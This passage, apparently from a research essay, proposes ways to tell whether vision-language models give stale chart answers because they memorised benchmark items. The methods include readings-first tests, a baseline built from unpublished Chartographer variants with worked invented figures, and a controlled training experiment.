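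One experiment is to have the model write down each city's income and rent before it sees the question, then ask the question in a separate call with the chart. Suppose the redrawn chart shows New York's rent as $1,500. If the model writes $1,500 but still answers "New York", it has read the chart and its answer has some other source. If it writes $3,450, the original value, that figure is too specific to be common knowledge and unlikely to be a random misreading. A single match could be luck, but several on the same chart would be strong evidence that the model has memorised the original.

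Old values would also be a better sign of memorisation than similar rationales, because rationales for the same answer share any claim that the answer requires. Anthropic dealt with the same problem in software tasks by having a Claude-based checker compare each solution with the official one, with instructions to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Shallow matching here means that the model reads the chart only coarsely, without recalling one it has memorised. This excludes cases where the chart's appearance triggers a memorised answer.

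| Test | Item memorisation | General knowledge | Shallow matching | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Old answer often returns, unless the picture triggers it | Old answer returns if it is a familiar fact | Old answer has no special advantage | Old answer is one guess among several |
| Charts made after training | Fewer stale predictions | No change if the subjects are as familiar | No change | No change |
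| Larger edits | Old answer persists while the chart is recognisable | Old answer persists | Old answer fades | No steady trend |
| Swap names, keep shapes | Old name | Old name if it is a familiar fact | New name, which is correct | Old name no more often than other wrong names |
| Readings first | Old values, or new values with the old answer | New values with the old answer, or values bent to fit the fact | Rough values that still favour the old answer | Errors unrelated to the old chart |

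Several of these predictions overlap, so a single test would rarely show which explanation is correct. The predictions of item memorisation and general knowledge differ most clearly for charts made after training, questions the model can complete word for word, and old values that nobody would know from general reading. The predictions of shallow matching differ from both when experimenters move the names or make larger edits.

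Asking for readings can change the result. Models compared charts more accurately in *ChartAB* when they first copied out the data, so some stale predictions would probably disappear under this test. If they did, that would suggest that the model could read the chart but had not done so carefully. This fits shallow matching but does not rule out a memory that the model uses only when it is unsure.

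### A baseline from unpublished variants

Another proposal needs no new charts. Each Chartographer question has ten variants, and any of them can serve as the starting chart. Suppose the correct answer is San Diego on one variant and Boston on another. If a model answers the first correctly but also answers "San Diego" on the second, its error has the same form as a stale prediction. The model can't have memorised "San Diego" from the original benchmark, where the answer was New York.

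The rate of such repeats estimates how often models repeat an old answer for reasons other than item memorisation. Let $s_{\text{pub}}$ be the stale rate when the published chart comes first, and $s_{\text{var}}$ the rate when an unpublished variant comes first. The excess is

$$E = s_{\text{pub}} - s_{\text{var}}$$

Only this excess is a candidate for item memorisation.

New York will still be the correct answer on some variants, and the experiment has to exclude these. A model that had memorised "New York" would get such a variant right from memory and could then repeat the answer on the next variant, so the baseline would include repeats caused by memorisation. It is also best to count only pairs of charts with different correct answers.

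Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with ten variants each, and the published answer is no longer correct on 850 of the 1,000 variants. The model gets 70 of the published charts right, and those 70 questions have 600 of the 850 variants. It gets 500 of the 850 right, and pairing each of these 500 with the other remaining variants of the same question gives 3,500 pairs with different correct answers.

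| Invented example | Published chart first | Unpublished variant first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting charts answered correctly | 70 | 500 |
| Pairs with different correct answers | 600 | 3,500 |
| Stale predictions | 72 | 280 |
| Stale rate | 12% | 8% |

The model made 72 stale predictions on the 600 variants, a rate of 12%, which is 4 percentage points above the baseline of 8%. At the baseline rate it would have made 48, so the other 24, a third of the total, might come from memorised items. If it had made only 48, there would have been no excess to attribute to memorisation.

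Unlike the coincidence formula, this baseline does not require guessing how many plausible answers a question has or assuming that models choose among them at random. A model that tends to confuse neighbouring bars or pick the first city in a list will do so on the variants too. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the baseline from the answers they already have.

### What the baseline assumes

The comparison is fair only if the published chart and the variants are equally difficult. On ChartMuseum the published charts may be easier, since models scored higher on them than on the variants. If the starting chart is easy, the comparison will include questions that the model can answer only when the picture makes the answer obvious. The model will then fail on more of the variants and make more stale predictions, whether or not it has memorised anything. Comparing the two rates only on questions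 where the model got both kinds of starting chart right would reduce this problem. The reconstruction should also replace the published image as the starting chart, so that all the charts have the same drawing style.

The changes also have to be similar in size. If most variants differ only a little from the published chart but a lot from one another, coarse reading will produce more repeats when the published chart comes first, which would look like memorisation. Chartographer stores the data behind every chart, so researchers could measure how far the bars move in each pair and compare pairs with similar changes.

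The effect of general knowledge is harder to remove. The published chart shows real data, so its answer is more likely than one from generated data to be a familiar fact. One check would be to calculate the excess separately for questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as the number of steps in the CharXiv staircase. Another would be to compare the excess on ChartMuseum between models that predate the benchmark and later ones.

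Memorisation can also make the baseline slightly too low, and therefore the excess too high, because a model that keeps answering "New York" on the variants has fewer chances to repeat "San Diego". Counting how often the model gives the published answer on these pairs would show whether this matters.

The variants must also be absent from the training data. Jiang and colleagues have released theirs publicly, so a model trained later may have seen them. This is easy to fix, because the generators can produce new variants from new seeds.

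In the invented example, three questions on which the model repeats its answer nearly every time could account for all 24 extra stale predictions. The calculation should therefore treat each question, not each pair of charts, as a separate piece of evidence. Those three questions would be the ones to examine with name swaps and readings.

### Testing the tests

None of these designs has a known success rate on charts. To measure a design's success rate, researchers could train an open model, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, on a random half of a set of new charts with their questions and answers. They could then make variants of all the charts and compare the stale rates for the two halves. This would extend Park and colleagues' experiments to charts.

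Random assignment removes the need for most of the assumptions behind the variant baseline. The two halves should be about equally difficult, contain equally familiar facts and change by similar amounts. If the stale rate were 15% for the charts in the training half and 8% for the others (again, invented figures), training on the items would account for the 7-point difference. Running the other tests on the same model would show how many of the memorised answers each test detects and how often it wrongly flags items in the untrained half.

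Experiments should vary the number of repetitions, from one exposure among many other examples to several full passes. A test that detects an answer after three passes may miss one that appeared only once, early in training. If so, a negative result on a commercial model would be weak evidence that the answer was absent from its training data.
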